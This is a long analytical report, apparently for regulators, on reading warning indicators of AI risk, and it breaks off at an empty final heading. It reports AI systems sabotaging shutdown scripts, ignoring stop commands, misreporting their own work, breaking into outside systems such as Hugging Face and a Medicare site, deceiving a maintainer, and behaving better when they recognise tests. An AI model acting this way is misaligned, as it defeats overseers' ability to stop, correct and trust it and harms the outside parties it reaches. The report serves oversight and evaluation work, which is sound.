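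| Staff safety concerns go unanswered for 30 days | Internal log, employees | Concerns raised | Share unanswered rises | A new reporting channel brought many at once | June |
| Corvane breaks its own safety framework | Yearly assessment, outside checks | Commitments due | Share broken rises | Corvane has started recording minor breaches | September |
| Tests miss planted faults | Outside evaluator | Faults planted | Share missed rises | This year's faults were harder | December |

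The second covers Corvane's chatbot and the agents built on the same model:

| Indicator | Source | Exposure | Warning direction | Innocent explanation | Last revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | Random sample of real conversations | Conversations checked, by topic | Rate rises | More users ask medical questions | September |
| Use of access that nobody granted | Network and permission logs | Runs with a live connection | Rate rises | The task was set up wrongly | December |
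| False accounts of its own actions | Agents' reports compared with logs | Tasks checked | Rate rises | The log is incomplete | December |
| Failure to stop when told | Surprise drills | Stop commands given | Rate rises | The instructions conflicted | June |
| Better behaviour in tests than in use | Matched requests in both settings | Pairs compared | Gap widens | Real requests are messier | September |
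| Worse results on an unchanged private test | Outside evaluator | Questions asked | Score falls | A new writing style confuses the scorer | December |

The regulator can use the innocent explanations to decide what to check next. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. One innocent explanation was that the instruction to finish the task conflicted with the instruction to allow the shutdown. When the researchers made it clear that shutdown took priority, sabotage became less common but didn't disappear for some models, so the conflict explained only part of it.

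It also helps to write down in advance whether a rise or a fall in an indicator counts as a warning, because the obvious choice can be wrong. Pherson Associates include a fall in reports of gang violence among their signs that one gang now dominates an area. A fall in staff complaints at Corvane could likewise mean that employees have given up, so the list tracks the share of complaints that go unanswered instead of the total.

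Several items could have the same cause. A rushed launch, for example, might shorten an evaluation, remove a test from the safety report and delay answers to staff. The regulator should then group the reports of these three problems, as it did with the events of the spring.

The revision dates show which items are due for review. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement in which the experts who led the drafting of that part of the Code say they wanted its text reviewed regularly, for example every two years. An overseer's own list needs review much more often, at least after every major release, because a new model can make an old test too easy.

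### When the indicator becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control people's behaviour. Suppose, for example, that late safety reports have had a ratio of 1.5, and the regulator starts fining developers for them. If only 5 in 100 failing developers and 5 in 100 sound ones then publish late, the ratio falls to 1, and whether a report is late no longer changes the odds that its developer is failing.

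Some of the failing developers may have met the deadline by planning better, and others by cutting the last two weeks of testing. The regulator can't tell which from the publication dates, but it can look at a measure that carries no reward, such as how many planted faults the developers catch. If they publish sooner and catch more, the improvement is probably real. If they catch fewer, the fines have probably made testing worse.

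Banking offers a possible example. In the study that found lending rates so informative about individual banks, the worst indicator was the ratio of a bank's capital to its risk-weighted assets, which regulators commonly use to judge safety. It caught only 7% of the problems and scored 2.86, meaning it gave warnings more often for healthy banks than for troubled ones. Weak banks may have made their ratios look good because regulators were watching, but we can't tell from the scores alone, because poor accounting could have the same effect.

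AI models can also exploit a measure without anyone at the company intending it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the example of a chatbot trained to get high satisfaction scores from users, which may learn to agree with everything they say because agreement raises its scores. Satisfaction was a reasonable sign of helpfulness until training rewarded it directly. For the same reason, Corvane's private test stops being useful if its questions leak into the training data.

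An indicator can also stop working because people acted on it properly. Berg and Pattillo noted that a successful warning system might stop working after publication, since governments could respond to its signals and avoid the crisis. The system would then appear to give more false alarms. An overseer should therefore record what a developer did after each warning, to tell prevented failures from false alarms.

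The regulator should publish what it measures but hide the details that would make cheating easy, such as the dates of drills, the planted faults and the private test questions. Keeping the indicators themselves secret would be worse, because developers can't meet a standard they don't know about, and secret rules invite accusations of unfairness. The regulator can change the hidden details regularly if it runs the old and new versions side by side once at each change.

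A requirement may still be worth enforcing when compliance no longer distinguishes good developers from bad ones. If fines make every developer publish its safety report on time, the regulator should set the likelihood ratio for punctuality to 1 and keep the fines.

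## What do the incident records of deployed AI systems show?

An overseer needs a record of what went wrong and when to check how well indicators predicted past failures. Nobody has a complete record for AI systems in ordinary use, because developers keep most of their logs private and small failures rarely reach the news. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has tried to collect the missing incidents by searching for failures that users post online.

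### How 3.4 million posts became 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, studied posts on X, formerly Twitter, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They wanted evidence from ordinary use because a model's behaviour in a laboratory test may be a product of the artificial set-up. They worked in four steps:

1. **Collection.** They searched for posts that mentioned an AI product, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm (such as "without permission" or "yikes"), and included an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
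2. **Screening.** A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly about something else. It had instructions to keep doubtful ones, and left 183,420.
3. **Scoring.** A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its screenshots. It gave a score from 0 to 9 for how credible the evidence of scheming or related behaviour was. A score of 5 meant clear evidence for which an innocent explanation was less plausible than a worrying one, and 895 posts scored at least that.
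4. **Removing duplicates.** Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups about the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The researchers checked every group of three or more posts by hand. That left 698 incidents.

The 183,420 posts that the study's abstract calls transcripts are just the ones that the first screen didn't rule out. Only about one in 200 of them scored 5 or more.

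Most of the incidents were minor. The study counted an incident as "scheming-related" even if it involved nothing more than disobedience or concealment, and 516 of the 698 incidents scored 5. Only 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9. In the one incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code. Other agents ignored commands to stop, or claimed to have done work they hadn't. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledged that ordinary incompetence could also explain the most damaging cases, such as a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business.

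Removing duplicates made a large difference, since 112 of the 895 posts were about a single agent that deleted a user's emails. The software also merged six separate cases of Claude deleting data, which the researchers had to split again. They also split five posts about Replit, a coding tool, into five incidents, but this looks like a mistake because, by their own description, two were later reports of events already on the list and one was a round-up of failures by several products. The first of the five appears to be the 2025 database deletion that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used as a case. It happened months before the study period began but counts towards October because somebody posted about it then. A few such errors barely change a total of 698, but Grabo's rule of filing events by when they happened would have prevented this dating error.

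### Why did the count rise?

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Chance can't explain it, since a count of 65 would normally vary by only about 8. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold, and the number with a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. The daily incident counts fit growth of 47% a month, or about 27% after the researchers allowed for the volume of both kinds of post.

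The count depends on four quantities:

incidents counted = tasks given to AI systems × misbehaviour per task × share that users notice and post × share that the method picks up

An overseer mainly wants to know the second quantity, but a rise in any of the others would also raise the count. If people gave agents three times as many tasks and became 1.6 times as likely to post about failures, the count would rise almost fivefold even if the agents behaved as before.

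People probably gave agents many more tasks. OpenClaw, a free framework for running AI agents, came out in November 2025, and several new coding models followed. According to Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, software developers posted most of the 2026 cases, and they were presumably among the first to use these tools heavily. The new models may also have been more prone to misbehave, or more capable of causing damage when they did. We can't separate these explanations using release dates because the new models and the extra use arrived together.

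The comparison with other posts partly rules out changed posting habits as an explanation for the rise in incidents. If people had only started to talk more about AI misbehaviour, credible incidents and flagged posts should have risen by about the same proportion. But incidents roughly tripled as a share of flagged posts, from 0.2% to 0.6%. Users may also have learned to attach better screenshots, however, and a widely shared story about deleted emails could have prompted others to post evidence of similar failures that they would once have kept to themselves.

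Scoring error affects the total more than the rise. The researchers tested the scoring model on 52 posts, and it agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other, but a test on 52 selected posts can't detect a rare error. If the model wrongly accepted one ordinary post in 250, it would produce over 700 false reports from 183,420 posts, most of the 895 it accepted. However, at a constant error rate, false reports would rise only 1.7-fold, as the flagged posts did. If the model wrongly accepted one post in 1,000, about 31 incidents in the first month and 53 in the last would be false. Without them, the count would rise from 34 to 266, or nearly eightfold.

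Scoring error could explain the rise only if the model became easier to fool as the posts changed, perhaps because logs from coding agents look more convincing than screenshots of chats. The researchers could check this by asking people to score a random sample of posts from each month without seeing the dates.

Testing the other explanations requires data on how much the agents were used, which only the developers have. If users gave their agents 10 million tasks in the first month and 49 million in the last, the rate would be 6.5 counted incidents per million tasks in both months, and extra use could account for the whole rise. If the number of tasks had only doubled from 10 million, the rate would have risen to 16 per million. Developers could also disclose figures for each model. If an older model's rate stayed the same while a newer one had a higher rate on similar tasks, the new model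 would be the likely cause. Developers could also check a random sample of their own logs, which would remove the dependence on what users notice and post.

### The count fell, then rose again

The think tank has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that the Observatory's update of 28 August 2026 listed 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. In the 30 days to 7 August, the Observatory recorded 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day, compared with a peak of 10.5 a day in March.

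If the method stayed the same, the count must have fallen by about half between March and June. Growth of 47% a month would have brought it to about 40 a day by June, but the actual figure was about 5. Projections from a fitted slope can therefore be badly wrong, even when the slope is based on hundreds of incidents. The June count was still more than twice the first month's 65, so an overseer could have called it an improvement or a deterioration depending on which month they compared it with.

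Publicity may have contributed to the July rise. News of the break-in at Hugging Face broke in the middle of that month, and readers may have been more likely to notice and report odd behaviour afterwards. The published totals imply 32 more incidents in the first week of August than in the first eight days of July. Either publicity or worse behaviour by agents could produce that pattern. Daily counts for each model, marked with the dates of news stories and releases, might help to separate the two effects.

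Databases built from news articles have a different counting problem. *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, an entry in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, records the study's nearly 700 cases as one incident. The monitor labelled most articles about the study as reports of an incident, but at least one as a hazard, meaning harm that might happen. The OECD also notes that incidents have had more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Measuring incidents as a share of AI news corrects for the amount of coverage, but not for how much the systems are used.

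Newly added records can also describe older events. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, surveyed 109 records added to the AI Incident Database from February to April 2026 and warned that not all of them described events in those months. An overseer who plots records by the date they were added may mistake a backlog of older incidents for a rise in failures.

### Good numbers and a bad feeling

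Most of these records begin only after a system is in use. In April 2025, however, OpenAI had a warning while it was still preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the update had done well in its standard tests and in a small trial with users, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable measurements and finished releasing the update on 25 April.

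Users soon found that the model flattered them, agreed with bad ideas and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests had measured sycophancy, a tendency to please users at the expense of being right or helpful.

The favourable numbers were weak evidence about whether the update was sycophantic. People often like a model that agrees with them, so perhaps 90 in 100 sound updates and 90 in 100 sycophantic ones would do well in a user trial, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. The testers' unease was vaguer but could be more informative. If testers feel that something is off with 40 in 100 sycophantic updates and 10 in 100 sound ones, their unease has a likelihood ratio of 4. It would raise a 5% starting probability of sycophancy to 17%, enough to justify a few days of testing for whatever was bothering them.

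OpenAI also had a reason to start higher than 5%. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that this had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Someone who considered in advance how a model might earn more thumbs-up ratings could have started at 20%, and the testers' unease would then have raised the probability to 50%.

This case looks easier in hindsight than it was. Experts may have felt uneasy about many earlier updates that turned out well, and the review doesn't report how often this happened. OpenAI has since said it would let such concerns block a launch even when the quantitative results looked good. The more often testers feel uneasy about good models, the more good launches this policy could block.

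### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against outside people or companies during tests. None of these agents was serving ordinary customers, but they reached real systems. The following table gives the main events in the order in which they happened:

| When it happened | Event | Who knew at the time | When the public learned |
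|---|---|---|---|
| Before July, dates not given | Earlier OpenAI models meet a weakness in their test environment and give up | Unclear | 20 July |
| April | The first of six Anthropic test runs in which Claude gets into outside systems | Apparently nobody | 30 July |
| Early May | OpenAI's agents work together on plans for the later break-in | Unclear | 5 August |
| Weeks before the break-in | Signs of uncontrolled behaviour among OpenAI's most advanced agents | Some OpenAI staff | Late August |
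| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, but not whose agents they were | 16 July, and 21 July for OpenAI's part |
| 25–28 July | Agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) target real people and organisations | AISI, from 28 July | 4 August |

The Institute for Security and Technology reported most of the details about OpenAI and Anthropic, drawing on the companies' disclosures. The account of what OpenAI's staff had noticed comes from Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Guardian.

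The events go back at least to April, but they were disclosed within about three weeks, which made it look as though agents had suddenly become uncontrollable. The disclosures clustered partly because one prompted a search for others. After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic went back through 141,006 old runs and found its six. In the Corvane file, by contrast, events that began close together reached the regulator over many months.

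If an overseer had recorded only "no breach" when OpenAI's earlier models gave up, that reassuring result would have applied only to those models. The record would also have left out evidence of a weakness that later models could exploit.

AISI made a similar mistake in its own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It also had no system for monitoring these tests live. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

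The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. AISI identified 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, spread over 10 runs. In the worst, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. An overseer could count this as 19 actions, 10 runs or one incident, and AISI cautioned that the 19 actions were not separate incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology reported 17 actions rather than 19.

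Mythos 5 produced 17 of the 19 actions, but it had more runs than any other model. It went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this wide in the same direction about one time in 60. They weren't independent, though, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The other five models took no such actions in 44 combined runs, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

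Experts disagree about what these incidents have in common. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that people had asked these systems to hack and they had done so. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research studies scheming, thought it significant that similar behaviour had appeared at several developers, all of which had strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought people were grouping different failures together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had connected its test on purpose. He thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

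The explanations are compatible. AISI's findings support part of Mitchell's, because the task was hard and faulty instructions sometimes led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. But AISI also found that agents broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Overlap between the reports weakens Hobbhahn's argument. Mythos 5 appears in both Anthropic's incidents and AISI's, and GPT-5.6 Sol in both OpenAI's and AISI's, so the AISI test adds less evidence about other developers' models than a separate disclosure would. Meta's incident, in which one of its models exploited a weakness at another company, adds more such evidence.

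### One case, four possible levels

The Institute for Security and Technology gave two reasons for its Level 2 rating of 6 August: the incidents had moved from test environments into real systems, and they all involved unauthorised resource acquisition. But the AISI case also involved deception and manipulation. Depending on which part of the published scale an analyst applies, that case alone could support four different levels:

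| Fact about the AISI case | Level it would support |
|---|---|
| It happened in a controlled test | 1 |
| It reached real people but was isolated | 2 |
| One system showed two or more indicators | 3 |
| One case showed three or more indicators | 4 |

Level 2 is a sensible overall judgement because the case was isolated and nobody has found resulting harm. But that judgement is based on severity, and an analyst who counted indicators would have reached a different level.

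The rule for Level 2 also changed between the two publications. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues required either incidents in real use or converging findings, but the August analysis joined the two conditions with "and". The change makes little difference to these incidents, but it would affect a case that met only one condition.

A level is useful for following a trend only if analysts apply it the same way each time. If a different analyst rated a similar case in 2027 by counting the indicators, the published level would rise from 2 to 4, and readers would think the danger had grown when only the method had changed. The institute could avoid this by stating whether each level requires all of its conditions or any one of them, then rating the 2026 cases again under that rule.

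### What a clean test result is worth

A test can mislead an overseer if the model recognises it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. On its measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test from a random pair, one from a test and one from real use, about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The same year, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. That is a minimum, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

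When models recognise tests, a safety measure can also look more effective than it is. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and the team found that this reasoning made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. These studies tested models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognising tests.

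A clean result can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model recognised the test. Suppose a test catches 90% of the dangerous models that don't recognise it and none of those that do, while 95% of safe models pass. An overseer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and the model passes.

| Chance that a dangerous model recognises the test | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of danger after a pass |
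|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11 | 3% |
| 50% | 0.58 | 13% |
| 80% | 0.86 | 18% |

If a model is likely to recognise that it is being tested, the overseer learns very little from even a demanding test. The table shows the worst case, in which a dangerous model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, though in practice it may misbehave anyway.

Models also mistake reality for a test. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude had been told there was no internet access. It reasoned that its planned action would be a genuine attack if it were on the real internet, then decided the environment was staged and went ahead. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found posts in which Gemini assumed that ordinary users were testing it. AISI could not establish when its agent understood that it was acting on real people. Bad behaviour in a test may therefore also be unrepresentative, if the model behaves worse when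 it believes nothing is at stake.

Posts about ordinary use partly avoid this problem because most users aren't running tests, but the posts don't show how much the system was used overall. Tests record the exact amount of use but may not resemble ordinary use, which is another reason to compare their results with samples of real sessions.

### Could an overseer have seen it coming?

At the start of July 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, a regulator could have read that agents in ordinary use sometimes ignored commands and lied about their work, and that experiments had produced signs of all seven loss-of-control indicators. Exercises run by the Institute for Security and Technology in 2025 had also found monitoring far behind what models could do. The latest reading, the observatory's June count, was about half of March's level and would have reassured a regulator that had seen it.

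Based on this record, an overseer could reasonably have asked every developer whether anyone watched tests of its agents as they ran and whether those tests had a working internet connection. The overseer could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face, because the most specific signs were still available only inside OpenAI.

A safety team at OpenAI could have known that earlier models had encountered the weakness, and some staff had noticed uncontrolled behaviour. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's agents had also shared information on an unauthorised message board for weeks, and re-created it after the company deleted it. Together, these three signs would have made a strong case for closing the weakness and watching the agents more closely. It is hard to say whether the signs would also have made a break-in look probable, because outsiders don't know how many similar oddities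 OpenAI saw that came to nothing. Outsiders also don't know whether any one person had seen all three signs.

Anthropic's logs contained the evidence, but apparently nobody had looked for it. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, or about 1,400, would have had only a 6% chance of seeing any of the six that mattered. Searching all the runs for connections to outside systems would have been far more likely to find them. Anthropic could have run such a search in May, when the first of the six was already in its records.

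## What does a developer's conduct over several years show?

Anthropic could report six bad runs because it had searched 141,006 test runs. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to report and would have looked safer. So an overseer can't judge developers by their incident counts alone, and also needs a record of what each one promised and what it then did.

### A ledger of promises

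The ledger has one line for each promise. The overseer copies the wording and the date, then adds what the developer did, when outsiders learned of it and how the developer explained itself. Here are entries for five developers:

| Developer | Promise | What the developer did | When outsiders learned | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: to pause training if safety measures fall behind | Dropped the promise on 24 February 2026 | The same day, from Anthropic | More competition, too little regulation |
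| OpenAI | September 2026: "employee-like access" for outside evaluators | Gave four groups narrower access in November 2026 | Within days, from OpenAI and the evaluators | No standards exist yet, and access will deepen |
| Google | July 2023: to publish safety reports on significant new models | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its first report three weeks later | On release | The release was experimental |
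| xAI | February 2025: a final safety framework within three months | Published it in August 2025 | When the deadline passed in May | None at the time |
| Z.ai | May 2024: to publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Had published none by June 2026 | When the deadline passed | It defers to government guidance |

The ledger should also include promises that developers kept. Suppose Corvane makes 40 promises and breaks four, while a rival makes two and breaks one. A list of only the broken promises would make Corvane look four times as bad, although it kept 90% of its promises and the rival kept half. A third company that promised nothing would have a perfect record. The overseer can avoid this by asking the same questions about every developer, such as what would make it pause, and entering "no promise" where a developer has made none.

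### What the public scorecards measure

Two public scorecards already assess many companies on the same questions. One comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) graded six companies, and the institute has published three more editions since. Its staff collect public evidence and survey each company. A panel of outside experts then gives each company a letter grade in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six areas, on a scale where 4 is an A, 2 is a C and 0 is an F.

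| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| *Average of these six* | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
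| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| *Average of all companies* | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| *Number of indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

Between the last two editions, the average score of all companies fell by 0.29. For the six companies that appear in every edition, it fell by only 0.11. OpenAI's letter grade dropped from C+ to C, but its score fell by just 0.03. If five experts grade each area, a drop of that size could come from one expert marking OpenAI one step lower in three areas. Two of the eight experts had also left the panel, and a new one had joined.

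DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell most of the way back. A company's safety practices probably don't improve and collapse that quickly, so changes in the questions, the panel or the available evidence are more likely explanations.

Whether a company answers the survey can also affect its score. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), xAI did not answer that year, for the first time since the first edition, and its score fell by 0.52. Meta had not answered for the December edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), but it answered in 2026 and its score rose by 0.22. xAI may have become more careless, or the experts may have had less information. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

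The institute's own views also affect the scoring. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. For an overseer who wants to know about testing, the grade for risk assessment is more useful than the overall score.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about 100 subjects, such as their training data. In the first edition, in 2023, the top scorers among ten companies got between 47 and 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. All eight companies that stayed for the second edition improved, by 19 points on average. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that the average then fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025,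 with Meta down from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

But the test had changed too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the team added new indicators, made several old ones stricter and scored four of the 13 companies for the first time. If those four averaged 25, the other nine averaged about 47, and adding the newcomers would account for 7 of the 18 lost points. It can't explain the falls at Meta and Mistral, which may have disclosed less, been scored on harder indicators, or both. The team could find out by scoring the companies' 2024 documents with the 2025 indicators.

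### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain that the old version defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures couldn't keep up.

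Version 3.0 dropped this in February 2026. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted by Firstpost. One executive argued that it made no sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The two main readings of this are weakening commitment, where Anthropic is now less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and reasonable revision, where it is as willing as before but has concluded that the old promise wouldn't work.

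Some of the evidence favours revision. Anthropic announced the change itself and had long described its approach as "iterative". The new policy requires risk reports and a safety roadmap, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on outside review of those reports. A company that only wanted fewer constraints would have had less reason to add these.

The timing supports the reading that Anthropic's commitment weakened. Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It dropped the promise in the same half-year that it built Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company restricted its release. A pause was therefore more likely to become necessary, and more expensive, than at any earlier time. However, competition is also a reason to doubt that a pause by one company would make anyone safer, so Anthropic's explanation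 fits both readings.

People also disagree about how firm the promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter there wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, which is a stronger claim than the word "implicitly" conveys. The ledger should therefore record both the published wording and what staff reportedly said about it, and note that the staff remarks come from one person's memory.

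The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) repeats this finding, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence. If four rivals retreat within a short period, they probably do so for a shared reason, such as competition. The retreat is then weaker evidence about Anthropic in particular than about how far anyone can rely on voluntary promises that become hard to keep. Published promises still have some value because they give outsiders something to check, though the blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider such promises worthless.

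### Late and missing safety reports

Press coverage from 2025 describes several late or missing safety reports. Google published its first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after people could use the model. xAI took about six weeks to publish one for Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate report and said this was because it was not a frontier model.

Google and OpenAI had both promised to report on significant new models, but the promise set no deadline and left "significant" undefined, so both could claim exceptions. A rushed developer would do so as readily as one that had lost interest in safety. An overseer can record each exception and check whether the developer applies it consistently. If OpenAI later published a full report on a model no more capable than GPT-4.1, its explanation for exempting GPT-4.1 would look weaker.

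The xAI and Z.ai entries are easier to judge because both companies had deadlines. xAI's framework was still a draft in the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but by the December edition the company had published a final version, about three months late. In the July edition, the institute also urged Z.ai to publish the framework it had promised at a summit in Seoul, and a year later the institute was still asking. Poor planning might explain a three-month delay, but it can't easily explain one of more than a year.

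A three-week delay in a safety report has been a stronger warning sign since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, because a responsible developer now has more reason to avoid one.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government. Documents that the government released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises, make it possible to divide up the delay:

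| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI apparently didn't know |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but hadn't told Australia |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 | Officials knew but the public didn't |

Some reports give 18 June, which was the date in San Francisco. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, which would cut the first period to 25 days and make OpenAI's monitoring look much better. The ledger should use the date in the official documents and note the disagreement.

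OpenAI could have detected the breach sooner if anyone had watched the agent live. It found the breach during a review of past runs that it began after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It then emailed a public mailbox for security tips at 2.42 in the morning, and nobody at the agency noticed the message until the following afternoon. The hole stayed open until 15 September, when officials took the site offline.

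Other organizations are often slow to give notice too. The agency that runs Medicare had itself taken at least 50 days to report 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was warning the owner of a system that was still vulnerable.

In OpenAI's favour, it reported a break-in that Australia's security agencies had missed. Suppose that 80 in 100 strongly committed developers would report such a break-in, and 40 in 100 weakly committed ones. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 for weak commitment. Suppose also that, among developers that report, 60 in 100 weakly committed ones would take a month to do so, and 30 in 100 strongly committed ones. The delay then has a ratio of 2. The two ratios cancel out, so the ledger should include both the report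 and the delay.

By mid-September OpenAI had introduced a framework for disclosing such incidents. The company reportedly promised to publish those ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. The Medicare notice took about 20. OpenAI had not made that promise in August, so the notice shouldn't go in the ledger as a broken promise, but outsiders can use the promise to judge how OpenAI discloses the next incident.

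### Pauses and a shelved model

Several developers slowed down in 2026 although no law required it. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August and paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described pausing riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

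These pauses are better evidence of commitment than a published policy, because they delayed products in a fast-moving market. They also make the abandoned pledges harder to interpret, since in February Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and in August it paused part of its training. The July 2026 scorecard covers neither these pauses nor the summer's break-ins, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

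But a developer with little interest in safety might also pause after a public scandal, and a model that ignores its limits is hard to sell. A pause would be stronger evidence if the developer had begun it before outsiders knew of any problem. The shelved release comes closest to this, because the developer found the trouble in internal tests.

Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. OpenAI could have fixed the problem in that time or lowered its standard. To find out, an overseer would need both models' results on the same internal test.

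### The developer that looks harder

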